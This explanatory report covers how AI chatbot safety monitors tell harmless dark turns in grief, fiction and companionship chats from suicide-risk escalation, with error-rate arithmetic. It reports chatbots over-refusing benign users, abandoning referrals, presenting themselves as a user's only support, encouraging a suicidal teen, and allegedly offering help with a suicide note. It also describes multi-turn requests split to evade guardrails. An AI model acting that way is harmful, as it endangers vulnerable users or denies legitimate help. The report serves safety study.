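# Telling Benign Topic Evolution from Harmful Escalation in Grief, Fiction and Companionship Chats

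## What is being told apart, and why is it hard?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude take part in many conversations about death. A small share of the people in them are thinking of killing themselves. Others are mourning, writing a novel, or looking for company. The companies run automated systems to find the people at risk. Some are message-level classifiers, which label each message as risky or not using little or none of the earlier conversation. Others are trajectory monitors, which judge risk from the course of a whole conversation, or of several. The task is hard for both because people in no danger also drift towards dark subjects, often using the same words as people at risk.

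Three people could type the same sentence to a chatbot, "I just want to be with her again." The first is a widower writing to a general-purpose chatbot three months after his wife's funeral. The second is a novelist writing the last line of a chapter, spoken by a character whose wife has died. The third is a man who lives alone and is writing at one in the morning to a companion bot, a chatbot built to act as a friend or partner, which he talks to every night. He means a former girlfriend who is alive and has moved to another city.

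A quick reader could misjudge all three cases by worrying about the widower and passing over the other two. Psychiatric Times' *What Constitutes “Too Sad”?* presents a case study of a 78-year-old man who had lost his wife, June, three months earlier and spoke of wanting to be "with June". His psychiatrist was worried at first, and the remark alone could not have reassured her. She asked about suicidal intent, a plan and access to lethal means, and was less worried after he denied all of them. She recommended an antidepressant and a grief group, and saw him often. Six months later he had regained much of the weight he had lost and was spending weekends at his grandchildren's sports events.

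The same wish can belong to someone who is seriously considering suicide. For *Understanding the influence of suicide bereavement on the cognitive availability of suicide* (2024), Jones, Quayle and colleagues interviewed 20 adults in the UK who had lost someone close to suicide. Six described thoughts of reunion with the dead person when they talked about how the loss had affected their thinking about their own suicide. This proportion can't be generalized to all mourners, because the study recruited people who had been preoccupied by the death, but it is enough reason not to treat the wish as harmless by default.

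The novelist may be giving her character one of her own thoughts, and nothing in the chapter would show it. The man with the companion bot has not mentioned death, so his sentence contains little that a suicide classifier could detect. He may still be in trouble if the nightly talks have replaced his friends and most of his sleep.

### What earlier messages can settle

Earlier messages help tell the two apart. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request which looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different after signs of distress. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. One user had set out a private code, with shapes and symbols for self-harm and colours for the level of risk, such as black for "intensely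 thinking of it" and red for "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not flag these messages, though anyone who had read the key would have understood them.

But earlier messages can also add to the doubt. Suppose the widower asked an hour before what to do with the painkillers left over from his wife's illness. He may have been clearing out a cupboard, or he may have been considering an overdose.

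Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue for judging chatbots on whole dialogues, but they also hold that no amount of text reliably reveals a person's state of mind. They write that two people can use similar language while one is agitated and the other settled, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Researchers would also need to ask users how they feel after a conversation and find out what they do next.

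### Two kinds of movement

Benign topic evolution is when a conversation moves to darker subjects without any rise in danger to the user or others. Harmful escalation is a move towards real danger. How dark the subject gets does not distinguish the two. A widower who goes from the funeral bill to his wife's last hours, and then to whether he will ever see her again, has changed the subject a great deal but may be in no more danger than when he started. Someone else may keep to practical matters, such as wills, passwords and who will take the dog, while getting steadily closer to a suicide attempt.

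A conversation can become more dangerous because the user's own state worsens, as when a wish to be dead turns into a plan. It can also become more dangerous because of what the user requests. A novelist might begin by asking how her character would feel and end by asking which dose would kill him. Anyone could use the answer to that last question, whatever her reasons for asking it.

It can also come from the chatbot's side. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each referral to a person or service outside the chat, with lines such as "you're the only one I can actually talk to". All the chatbots made a referral at the start. Their behavior differed after the refusals, and those that stopped recommending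 outside help sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

Claude did ask about the user's safety in the same reply, and a study with no human participants cannot show whether such an answer harms anyone. Still, every chatbot received the same scripted wording, so the differences between them were in their replies, and a monitor that reads only the user's messages would miss them. Replies are also at issue in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Morrin and colleagues recount the allegation that ChatGPT offered to help with a suicide note during those conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations.

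### Passive ideation, active ideation, plan and intent

For the user's own state, clinicians have a shared vocabulary. The *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, a structured interview, sorts suicidal thoughts into five levels:

1. Wish to be dead. The person wishes to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up.
2. Non-specific active suicidal thoughts. The person has thought of suicide, but not of how.
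3. Active ideation with a method, without intent. The person has thought of at least one way to do it, but has no specific plan and does not mean to act.
4. Active ideation with some intent, without a specific plan.
5. Active ideation with a specific plan and intent. The person has worked out at least some of the details and has some intention of carrying them out.

Level 1 is passive ideation, a wish to be dead or not to wake up, without thoughts of killing oneself. Levels 2 to 5 are active ideation, meaning thoughts of killing oneself, with or without a method, plan or intent. People easily confuse method, plan and intent. Someone who has thought of an overdose but never of when or where has a method but no plan. Someone who tells the interviewer "I have the thoughts but I definitely will not do anything about them" has no intent.

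The interviewer asks everyone the first two questions and continues to levels 3, 4 and 5 only if the answer to the second is yes. Further questions cover how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can control them, what holds the person back from acting on them, and the reasons for them. A separate part of the interview covers behaviour, including attempts and preparations such as giving valuables away or writing a note. In this part, the instructions say the clinician may infer intent from the act and its circumstances, even if the person denies it. A shorter screening version, Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, has six questions, five on thoughts and one on behaviour, and three risk bands from low to high.

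The widower's sentence is either level 1 on this scale or not on it at all. Wanting a dead wife back is not yet wanting to die, and an interviewer would have to ask which he meant. In the novelist's draft, the levels describe a character. The man who misses his former girlfriend has so far said nothing that the scale covers.

*An empirical investigation of the distinction between passive and active* (2023) gives some reason for caution about building a monitor that watches for users to move up through the levels in order. The study used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers which tend to go together. Passive and active thoughts formed two factors, though the two were highly correlated and some thoughts belonged partly to both. The researchers nonetheless concluded that passive and active ideation are distinct rather than gradients of one underlying thing. If they are right,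 a user may express a wish to be dead without being on the way to a plan, or have a plan without ever having mentioned the wish.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag on a conversation that isn't dangerous. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous conversation that the monitor doesn't flag. Real counts make the remaining terms easier to follow. Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random from their 20,000, and clinicians, working blind, marked those that contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The researchers compared these marks with the flags from a language model, which had assessed each conversation four times and flagged it when at least three runs found possible risk.

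| | Clinicians confirmed risk | Clinicians found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 5 (false alarms) | 11 |
| Not flagged | 0 (misses) | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags (6 of 6, or 100%). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone (589 of 594, or 99.2%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous (6 of 600, or 1%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous (6 of 11, or 54.5%). Engineers often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". The monitor left nearly every harmless conversation alone, but almost half of its flags were still wrong because harmless conversations were far more common. The researchers deliberately set it up to tolerate false alarms, since clinicians were to review the flags and a false alarm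 was less harmful than a miss.

These counts call for caution because, with only six confirmed cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 54%, and four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The base rate comes from a mental health support app, and danger is probably rarer in a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure is per user and excludes people with passing or passive thoughts.

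More importantly, "risk" in the table means that clinicians read a conversation and recorded suicidal thoughts or self-injury in it. Nobody followed the users to learn who came to harm. A person who planned an attempt but typed nothing about it would count as one of the 589.

Clinicians do seem to agree on whether a conversation contains suicidal talk. In the wider Ash audit, they gave the same answer in 332 of 343 cases. Agreement was lower, at 71 to 77%, when OpenAI asked clinicians whether a chatbot's reply to a user in difficulty was desirable. The two exercises used different material, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that recognising suicidal talk is easier than knowing how to respond to it.

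### Three questions behind one flag

The right response to a flag depends on whether it was raised because the person may be in danger, the content may be dangerous to provide, or the relationship with the chatbot may be doing harm.

OpenAI's moderation tool for developers distinguishes a speaker's intentions from the content of the text. One category covers text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, another covers a speaker's own intention to self-harm, and a third covers instructions. A chapter about a suicide can therefore be classed as depiction but not as instructions. Fiction can still be misclassified, because a first-person narrator may also declare an intention to self-harm, and the tool receives only the submitted text. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block, and warns that even a refusal can be flagged because it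 discusses harmful content.

Some flags are based on the subject of a chat and don't indicate that the user is at risk. Anthropic's Claude app shows a banner with crisis services when a user may be expressing suicidal thoughts, but also when the user is working with fiction that centres on suicide. A novelist who sees the banner, or anyone counting banners, would be wrong to treat it as a judgement about her safety. Another error is over-refusal, which means declining or cutting short a harmless request, such as when the chatbot refuses to help the novelist with her dialogue.

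The moderation tool has no category for the user's relationship with the chatbot. OpenAI treats that separately as emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot that displaces other people or harms daily life. Its test results suggest that the distinction is real. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.874 out of 1 on conversations about self-harm intent but only 0.507 on emotional reliance. By October, the scores were 0.933 and 0.976. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the scores do not describe ordinary use. Still, a developer who checked only for self-harm intent in August would have thought the model was doing fairly well.

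Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the things that can go wrong while every message looks acceptable. A crisis line number may be irrelevant to the man at one in the morning, and there is no dangerous information to withhold from him. By contrast, if the widower has a plan and asks for help wording a letter to his children, the letter itself may be harmless, but he may be in more danger than anyone else in the example.

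## How does a system read risk across a whole conversation?

Companies moved beyond assessing single messages partly because earlier messages can change what a later one means, and partly because a chatbot's own behaviour can change as a conversation grows. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI attributed the weakness of ChatGPT's safeguards in long chats to its safety training, parts of which may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content, usually because they underestimated its severity, and that it was working on safeguards that carry over between chats.

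In the hotline example, the user had already told ChatGPT that they intended to die, and its replies still got worse. Collecting more of the user's words would not fix that, which is another reason for a monitor to read the replies too. Anthropic describes a related difficulty from tests in which Claude took over a conversation that had already gone wrong. Claude reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, which makes it harder to change direction.

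### The case for trajectories

Morrin and colleagues argue for judging whole dialogues because harm can develop slowly. Most safety tests, they write, grade a single reply or the end of a short script, often of about five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They compare such testing to aiming an alcohol programme only at people who are visibly jaundiced. They cite Microsoft, which temporarily capped Bing chatbot sessions in 2023 after finding that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone. They also cite a 40-turn OpenAI test on suicide and self-harm, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was steadier.

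One proposal is for researchers to report what happens turn by turn, such as when the chatbot first confirms a delusion, when it first steps in, and whether it keeps stepping in. They would also check short tests against long, realistic ones and, using a method from outcome studies, count how many turns usually pass before the first high-risk cue appears.

The article is a viewpoint, not an experiment, and is mainly about testing chatbots. It warns that similar language can come from very different mental states. This is a bigger problem for a live monitor than for a tester, because a tester can question volunteers afterwards, while a monitor has only the conversation, however long it is. Morrin and colleagues do think trajectory measures could guide live interventions, but they caution that excessive interruption may drive users away.

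### What OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed

In May 2026, OpenAI announced new training for ChatGPT as part of its answer to the long-chat problem. ChatGPT already has access to earlier messages within a chat, and the training changes how it uses them. When signs of distress have built up, it should treat even an ordinary-looking request with more caution, by withholding harmful details, calming the situation or steering the user towards help. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

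A system may not be able to read messages from earlier chats, so OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT is supposed to use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not for general personalisation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context may be relevant and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but does not give a number of days.

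Turning off ChatGPT's memory and personalisation features does not disable safety features that draw on earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. OpenAI keeps copies of temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but the page does not apply that limit to the summaries.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that it had designed to resemble high-risk situations, and reported these improvements in the rate of safe responses:

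| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The tests also show only that ChatGPT responded safely more often when there was danger. They did not measure how often it wrongly detected danger.

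OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI also tested whether adding this safety context made ordinary conversations worse, and found that responses were broadly comparable and users had no meaningful preference. That is reassuring for everyday topics such as recipes and homework, but OpenAI reported no separate result for a harder case, a harmless conversation about death that follows an alarming note from an earlier chat.

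Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Parental alerts are a different mechanism from safety summaries, and a new account has no history to summarise. But a system shouldn't need history to act on an explicit statement, and if it fails to do so, remembering subtle cues better is of limited use.

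Anthropic trains Claude to respond with care and point people towards human support. It separately runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations in the Claude app. When the classifier detects that support might help, the app shows a crisis banner listing helplines, chat services and local resources. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries.

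Anthropic designed the classifier to detect fiction centred on suicide and people asking how to help someone else in distress, so it also flags conversations in which the user is not in danger. The banner does not by itself stop Claude from helping the novelist with her chapter, so Anthropic can show it widely. The same threshold would be a poor choice for a system that ended conversations or called somebody.

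Keeping the classifier separate may have another advantage. Claude may be inclined to continue in the direction of its earlier replies, while a classifier outside the conversation has no replies to be consistent with. Anthropic does not specify how much weight the classifier gives to earlier messages, so it is unclear how far the classifier counts as a trajectory monitor.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a two-step design. A light, context-aware classifier sorts each user message into safe, self-harm or harm to others. Anything it flags goes to a slower reasoning step, which tries to separate real risk from metaphor, exaggeration and reflection on past events. The chatbot receives guidance on how to respond only if this step confirms the risk. The design suits the widower because much of his talk is about the past. However, the reasoning step can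 only remove false alarms, because it never receives a dangerous message that the classifier has marked as safe.

### TrajSafe: a monitor that advises the assistant

Most of these systems only flag possible risk. TrajSafe, a monitor that Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) built in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, also selects what the assistant should do next. They designed it for misuse, such as a user getting help with ransomware one harmless-looking step at a time, but it is useful here because they explicitly trained it to leave harmless conversations alone.

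Training takes place in a conversation with three parties, all of them language models. Each turn has three steps:

1. A simulated user with a hidden goal, either benign or malicious, writes a message.
2. The monitor reads the message and the conversation so far, including its own earlier advice, but not the goal. It either passes, which means staying silent, or writes an instruction for the assistant.
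3. The assistant answers the user with that instruction in its context. The user does not see the instruction.

The monitor has twelve possible actions, in five families:

| Family | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Engage | Answers normally, or adds a caveat or a safety-relevant fact |
| Probe | Asks what the user means, what the user's role is, or where the conversation is heading |
| Shape | Answers in more general terms, only in part, or in a safer frame |
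| Divert | Offers a safer goal, sends the user to a specialist, or refuses one part and helps with the rest |
| Hard refuse | Declines with a brief explanation and no alternative |

After teaching the monitor this format from examples, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and a score tells it which worked. At each turn they sampled two alternative pieces of advice and followed both, so that the monitor could learn how different interventions played out from the same point. The score for a finished conversation was

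R = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × s

where h is the harmfulness of the conversation, from 0 to 1, as judged by a separate classifier, and s rewards a sensible amount of intervention. Let T be the number of turns and n the number on which the monitor did anything other than pass.

- For a benign goal, s is 1 if n = 0. Otherwise it is 0.3 × (T − n)/T.
- For a malicious goal, s is 0 if n = 0 and 1 if n is 1 or 2. It then falls by 0.3 for each further intervention, down to a minimum of 0.

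In a harmless conversation of five turns, h = 0 and a monitor that stays silent throughout scores 1. If it intervenes once, s drops to 0.24 and the total to 0.62. A second intervention lowers the total by only another 0.03, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the first interruption.

Guo and colleagues then tested TrajSafe on 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios that were not used in its training. They compared it with two guardrail classifiers from Meta's Llama Guard series and a third from OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard. When a guardrail flagged something, the system inserted a warning to the assistant. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of malicious conversations in which the assistant produced something harmful, and the second is the percentage of benign conversations in which it refused unnecessarily.

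| Safeguard | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 / 8.9 | 42.4 / 21.2 | 14.4 / 12.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (prompt and response) | 53.0 / 23.3 | 24.2 / 32.9 | 12.1 / 18.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 (prompt and response) | 51.5 / 31.5 | 22.0 / 41.8 | 12.1 / 17.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (prompt and response) | 37.1 / 32.2 | 19.7 / 34.9 | 11.4 / 17.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (prompt only) | 29.5 / 55.5 | 14.4 / 62.3 | 6.1 / 53.4 |
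| TrajSafe | 9.8 / 11.6 | 0.8 / 21.9 | 0.8 / 15.1 |

With GPT-5-mini as the assistant, the strictest guardrail led to unnecessary refusals in 78 of the 146 benign conversations, compared with 22 for TrajSafe and 18 with no safeguard. The guardrails and TrajSafe all received the full conversation history at every turn, so having the history was not enough to prevent over-refusal. How a monitor learns to use the history seems to matter a great deal.

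The comparison somewhat favours TrajSafe, because the researchers trained it on scenarios from the same benchmark, while the guardrails came ready-made and could do little more than trigger a warning. On tasks from a different source, AgentHarm, TrajSafe again let through less harm than gpt-oss-safeguard (15.4% against 32.7% with Llama-3.1-8B). The paper gives only harm scores for that test, so it is unknown whether TrajSafe's over-refusal rate would also stay low on these tasks.

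TrajSafe is harder to apply to grief, fiction and companionship chats because its users were all simulated, each conversation was a single session, and every goal was either benign or malicious. A widower considering an overdose fits neither label. He means no harm to anyone else, but a monitor should still intervene. TrajSafe's reward also penalizes all interventions on a benign goal equally, whether they are gentle questions or flat refusals. It would have penalized the bereaved man's psychiatrist for asking the questions that reassured her. A version for suicide risk would need to penalize questions much less than refusals.

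### GAUGE: measuring the emotional pull of a reply

TrajSafe works from what the user and the assistant write. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) propose GAUGE, a measure that uses what the assistant was close to writing. They are concerned about chatbots that deepen a young person's distress without using abusive language. One of their examples is Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a close attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. When he asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?", it replied, "... please do, my sweet king," which a filter for hostile or obscene language would not flag.

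A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. GAUGE uses these probabilities as follows:

1. It takes a list of words from the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a dictionary that links words to emotions. At each step of the reply it records how probable each of them was, whether or not the model went on to use it.
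2. It averages these values over the whole reply. The result, z, is a list of numbers with one entry for each emotion word.
3. In an earlier calibration stage, the researchers ran the same calculation on dialogues from DiaSafety, a dataset with safe and harmful labels. They built up a set of weights, λ, by moving it towards the z of each harmful dialogue and away from the z of each safe one.
4. For a new reply, GAUGE compares z with λ.

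The comparison gives two scores. The Negative Risk Shift is the cosine similarity of λ and z, which is high when the two lists point in the same direction. A high score means the reply made emotion words probable in the pattern typical of harmful dialogues. The Absolute Risk Potential is a weighted average of how far each word's value lies from its usual level, and is meant to detect a conversation that stays bleak without getting bleaker.

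Despite its name, the Negative Risk Shift compares each reply with a fixed pattern rather than with the previous reply. To see whether a conversation was escalating, a developer would have to follow the scores from turn to turn. The developer would also need access to the model's internal probabilities, but the calculation added only 2 to 3% to the running time.

The researchers tested GAUGE on DiaSafety dialogues that they had not used to calibrate it. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful dialogue scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. GAUGE reached 0.67, better than the alternatives (Llama Guard 3 reached 0.59), but it would still rank about one pair in three wrongly. The gap was much larger in a second test, which used 299 prompts unsuitable for children. GAUGE failed to stop 18 of them and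 Llama Guard 3 failed to stop 291. However, the second test included only prompts that should be refused, so a system that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

False alarms are a particular worry for GAUGE because it is built on emotion words. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a supportive reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" might receive a high risk score. A good reply to a mourner names the loss, and one that helps a novelist with a death scene has to be full of grief and fear. GAUGE could score both as harmful because of this language.

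In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft also look only at the chatbot's side, but they count eight specific behaviours instead of measuring emotional tone. These include claiming to have feelings or a body, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake, and presenting itself as better than human company. A small classifier picks out suspect replies, and a larger language model then confirms or rejects each one. Averaged across the eight behaviours, 86% of the combined system's flags were correct on replies labelled by a person, and it found 76% of the instances.

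Akpinar and colleagues say that one flag is not evidence of harm, and they look for clusters. In 705 conversations from people whose chats had shown signs of delusion, a behaviour that appeared in one reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next. Looking for clusters could help when a man talks to his companion bot every night and his own messages contain little to detect. It would show that the bot repeatedly encourages him to come back, but not whether he has stopped seeing his friends. Akpinar and colleagues leave it to future research to establish which patterns predict harm to users.

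### How a harmless conversation could look like escalation

The published tests of these designs do not treat mourners, novelists or lonely people who are in no danger as separate groups. Most of the ways a monitor could misjudge these people are therefore possibilities inferred from how the systems work, and have not been measured.

A system could keep a risk score that rises with every dark remark and never falls. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) describe a partly similar score in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They designed it to catch users who split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, not users at risk of suicide. It combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. The disclosure signal cannot fall if the system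 only adds to its record. For long sessions, they suggest letting old entries fade.

The signal for distance from the opening is the more worrying one because it treats a change of subject as risk. The widower's move from the funeral bill to the hope of seeing his wife again would raise his score, while the score would hardly rise for someone who says in the first message that they want to die and keeps talking about it. Mishra and colleagues also found evidence that the signal is weak. With its default weights, the combined score reached an AUROC of only about 0.60 on their first benchmark. When they searched for better weights on a later version, the best mix gave distance no weight. Their benchmark paired each attack with a harmless conversation on the same topic, so distance could do little to separate the two. The same problem arises with grief, because people in danger and people who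 are not talk about much the same things. Their main detector is a trained model that performs better, though it still uses distance as one of its inputs.

Letting a risk score fade over time helps only in part. Suppose a monitor multiplies its old score by 0.8 at every turn and then adds points for the new message. A single explicit statement worth 1 point fades to 0.33 after five turns that add no points, as it probably should. But if every message from a mourner adds 0.2, his score climbs towards 1, because 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1. After an hour of talking about a death, he could score nearly the same as someone who has just disclosed a wish to die. Faster fading would lower the mourner's score, but a real disclosure would also fade sooner. The Ash chatbot uses a fixed limit instead. Stamatis and colleagues report that confirmed risk triggers closer monitoring for at most five turns, while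 the chatbot's classifier continues to check new messages.

Summaries can also mislead by leaving out context, even when they are accurate. Suppose the novelist spends an evening on a chapter in which a man counts out his pills, and the note reads "user discussed an overdose and described a wish to die." That is accurate about the words in the chat but omits that they belonged to a character. If she asks the next day how long a prescription lasts, the note makes an ordinary question look like preparation. A note about the widower's chat could likewise record his question about leftover painkillers but omit that he was clearing out a cupboard.

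OpenAI's scores for relevance and factuality do not rule this out. A factuality score can measure whether the contents of a note are true, but not necessarily whether a missing detail would have changed its meaning. The detail that makes a conversation harmless may also look irrelevant to safety, and so be dropped first. A sensible rule would require every note to record who was speaking (the user, a character or someone the user was quoting) and any innocent explanation the user gave.

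Fiction can mislead even a monitor that has the whole text. Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on conversations from Replika, a companion app, and the larger language model flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming a physical body. Actions between asterisks, the usual way to write stage directions in role-play, appeared in 77.1% of the flagged replies and 25.1% of the others. The researchers could not tell without more human labels whether the model was mistaking role-play for literal claims. TrajSafe made a clearer error of this kind in a test of medical knowledge, where it treated an exam question about an invented patient as a real consultation and had the assistant recommend a specialist instead of answering.

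Finally, an early label can affect how a system interprets everything that follows. OpenAI wants earlier signs of distress to change how ChatGPT reads a later request. This catches the danger when the signs are real, but it also turns one early misreading into several. If a monitor has wrongly flagged the widower as suicidal, his question about wills looks like a plan, and his irritation at a third hotline number may look like a refusal of help. TrajSafe could be prone to this error because its input includes its own earlier advice along with the conversation, so a mistaken warning on the second turn is still there on the fifth.

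Direct evidence on whether an early label persists is thin and points both ways. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a simulated parent asked how to hide spyware on a son's phone, and TrajSafe had the assistant refuse. TrajSafe did not intervene when the parent asked about open, legitimate parental controls. It intervened again when the parent returned to secret monitoring, then allowed the last two requests, which were harmless. The early label did not persist, but this was a single conversation, and its harmless requests were plainly worded. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) measured exaggerated refusals in four models, using 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. The models complied less and refused more as the turns went on. However, the researchers attribute this to the models losing track of the context, and each model was given at most its four most recent replies, so an early label could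 have persisted only indirectly.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by placing one ambiguous message, such as the widower's question about the painkillers, after several different histories: an ordinary chat, a harmless conversation about the funeral, the same funeral conversation with a mistaken warning inserted, and a conversation in which the user had disclosed a plan. A good monitor should react strongly when the user had disclosed a plan. If it reacted almost as strongly after the mistaken warning, it would be relying more on its own label than on anything the widower had written.

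## How often is an alarm false?

The share of a monitor's alarms that are real, its positive predictive value (PPV), depends on its sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are dangerous and set off an alarm. The denominator adds to this the share that are harmless but set one off by mistake.

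Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide figures for the formula in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. They tested a filter from Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. It checks each message separately for eight kinds of crisis, including suicide, self-harm, abuse and psychosis. The first test used 1,800 messages written by language models, 900 involving a crisis and 900 harmless. The filter caught 891 of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the harmless ones, for a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992.

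In real use, far fewer than half of all messages would be crises. If 2% were, then 10,000 messages would include 200 crises, and the filter would catch 198 of them. It would also flag about 78 of the 9,800 harmless messages, so about 28% of its 276 alarms would be false.

The second test used 794 messages related to mental health, from a dataset published by the chip company NVIDIA. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 0.982, but specificity fell to 0.859. The same sum now gives 196 real alarms and about 1,382 false ones, a PPV of 12%. Nelson and colleagues also ran two general-purpose filters on both sets of messages:

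| Filter | Messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily's | 0.990 | 0.992 | 72% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | Verily's | 0.419 | 0.999 | 90% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | Verily's | 0.759 | 0.756 | 6% |
| Verily | NVIDIA's | 0.982 | 0.859 | 12% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | NVIDIA's | 0.882 | 0.899 | 15% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | NVIDIA's | 0.907 | 0.886 | 14% |

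OpenAI's tool has the highest PPV on Verily's messages, but it missed 523 of the 900 crises, partly because it has no categories for some of them, such as neglect. Even among the suicide messages, it caught only about two thirds. A filter can achieve a high PPV by flagging only the plainest cases, so PPV means little without sensitivity.

### The sum at OpenAI's prevalence figures

A base rate of 2% is probably much too high for a general-purpose chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI published the estimate of 0.15% of weekly users mentioned earlier, and also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The share of messages is lower even though it covers more than explicit planning or intent, presumably because people at risk also send many messages about other things.

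| Base rate | PPV at Verily's first result | PPV at Verily's second result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the example above) | 72% | 12% |
| 0.15% (OpenAI, users per week) | 16% | 1% |
| 0.05% (OpenAI, messages) | 6% | 0.3% |

The bottom row is the fairer comparison, because Verily's filter judges messages. At the filter's better result, about 16 alarms would be false for every real one. The middle row applies only to a monitor that judged each user once a week with the same accuracy. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people. A monitor with a specificity of 0.992 would find nearly all of those people and wrongly flag another 6.4 million.

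These calculations somewhat overstate how often Verily's filter is wrong, because OpenAI's rates cover only suicide and some of the "false" alarms would be about real crises of other kinds. The rates are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in how something this rare is measured can change the estimate a great deal. It also accepts some false positives in order to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

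For half the alarms to be real at a base rate of 0.05%, a filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 2,000, a specificity of 99.95%. By a standard rule of thumb, if n trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. To prove it was this good, the filter would have to process 6,000 harmless messages without a false alarm, and Verily's first test had 900. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will raise many false alarms where crises are rare, and that a person should check the alarms before anyone acts on them.

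### Fifty checks in one chat

The sums so far treat each message as a single check, but a message-level filter checks a long chat many times. With a specificity of 0.992, the chance that it gets through 50 harmless messages without a false alarm is 0.992 multiplied by itself 50 times, if the errors are independent:

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.67 = 0.33

So a harmless 50-message chat has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. If the man with the companion bot sent 50 messages a night, the chance over a week would be 94%. The filter would need a specificity of about 99.98% per message to keep the chance of a false alarm in a single 50-message chat to 1%.

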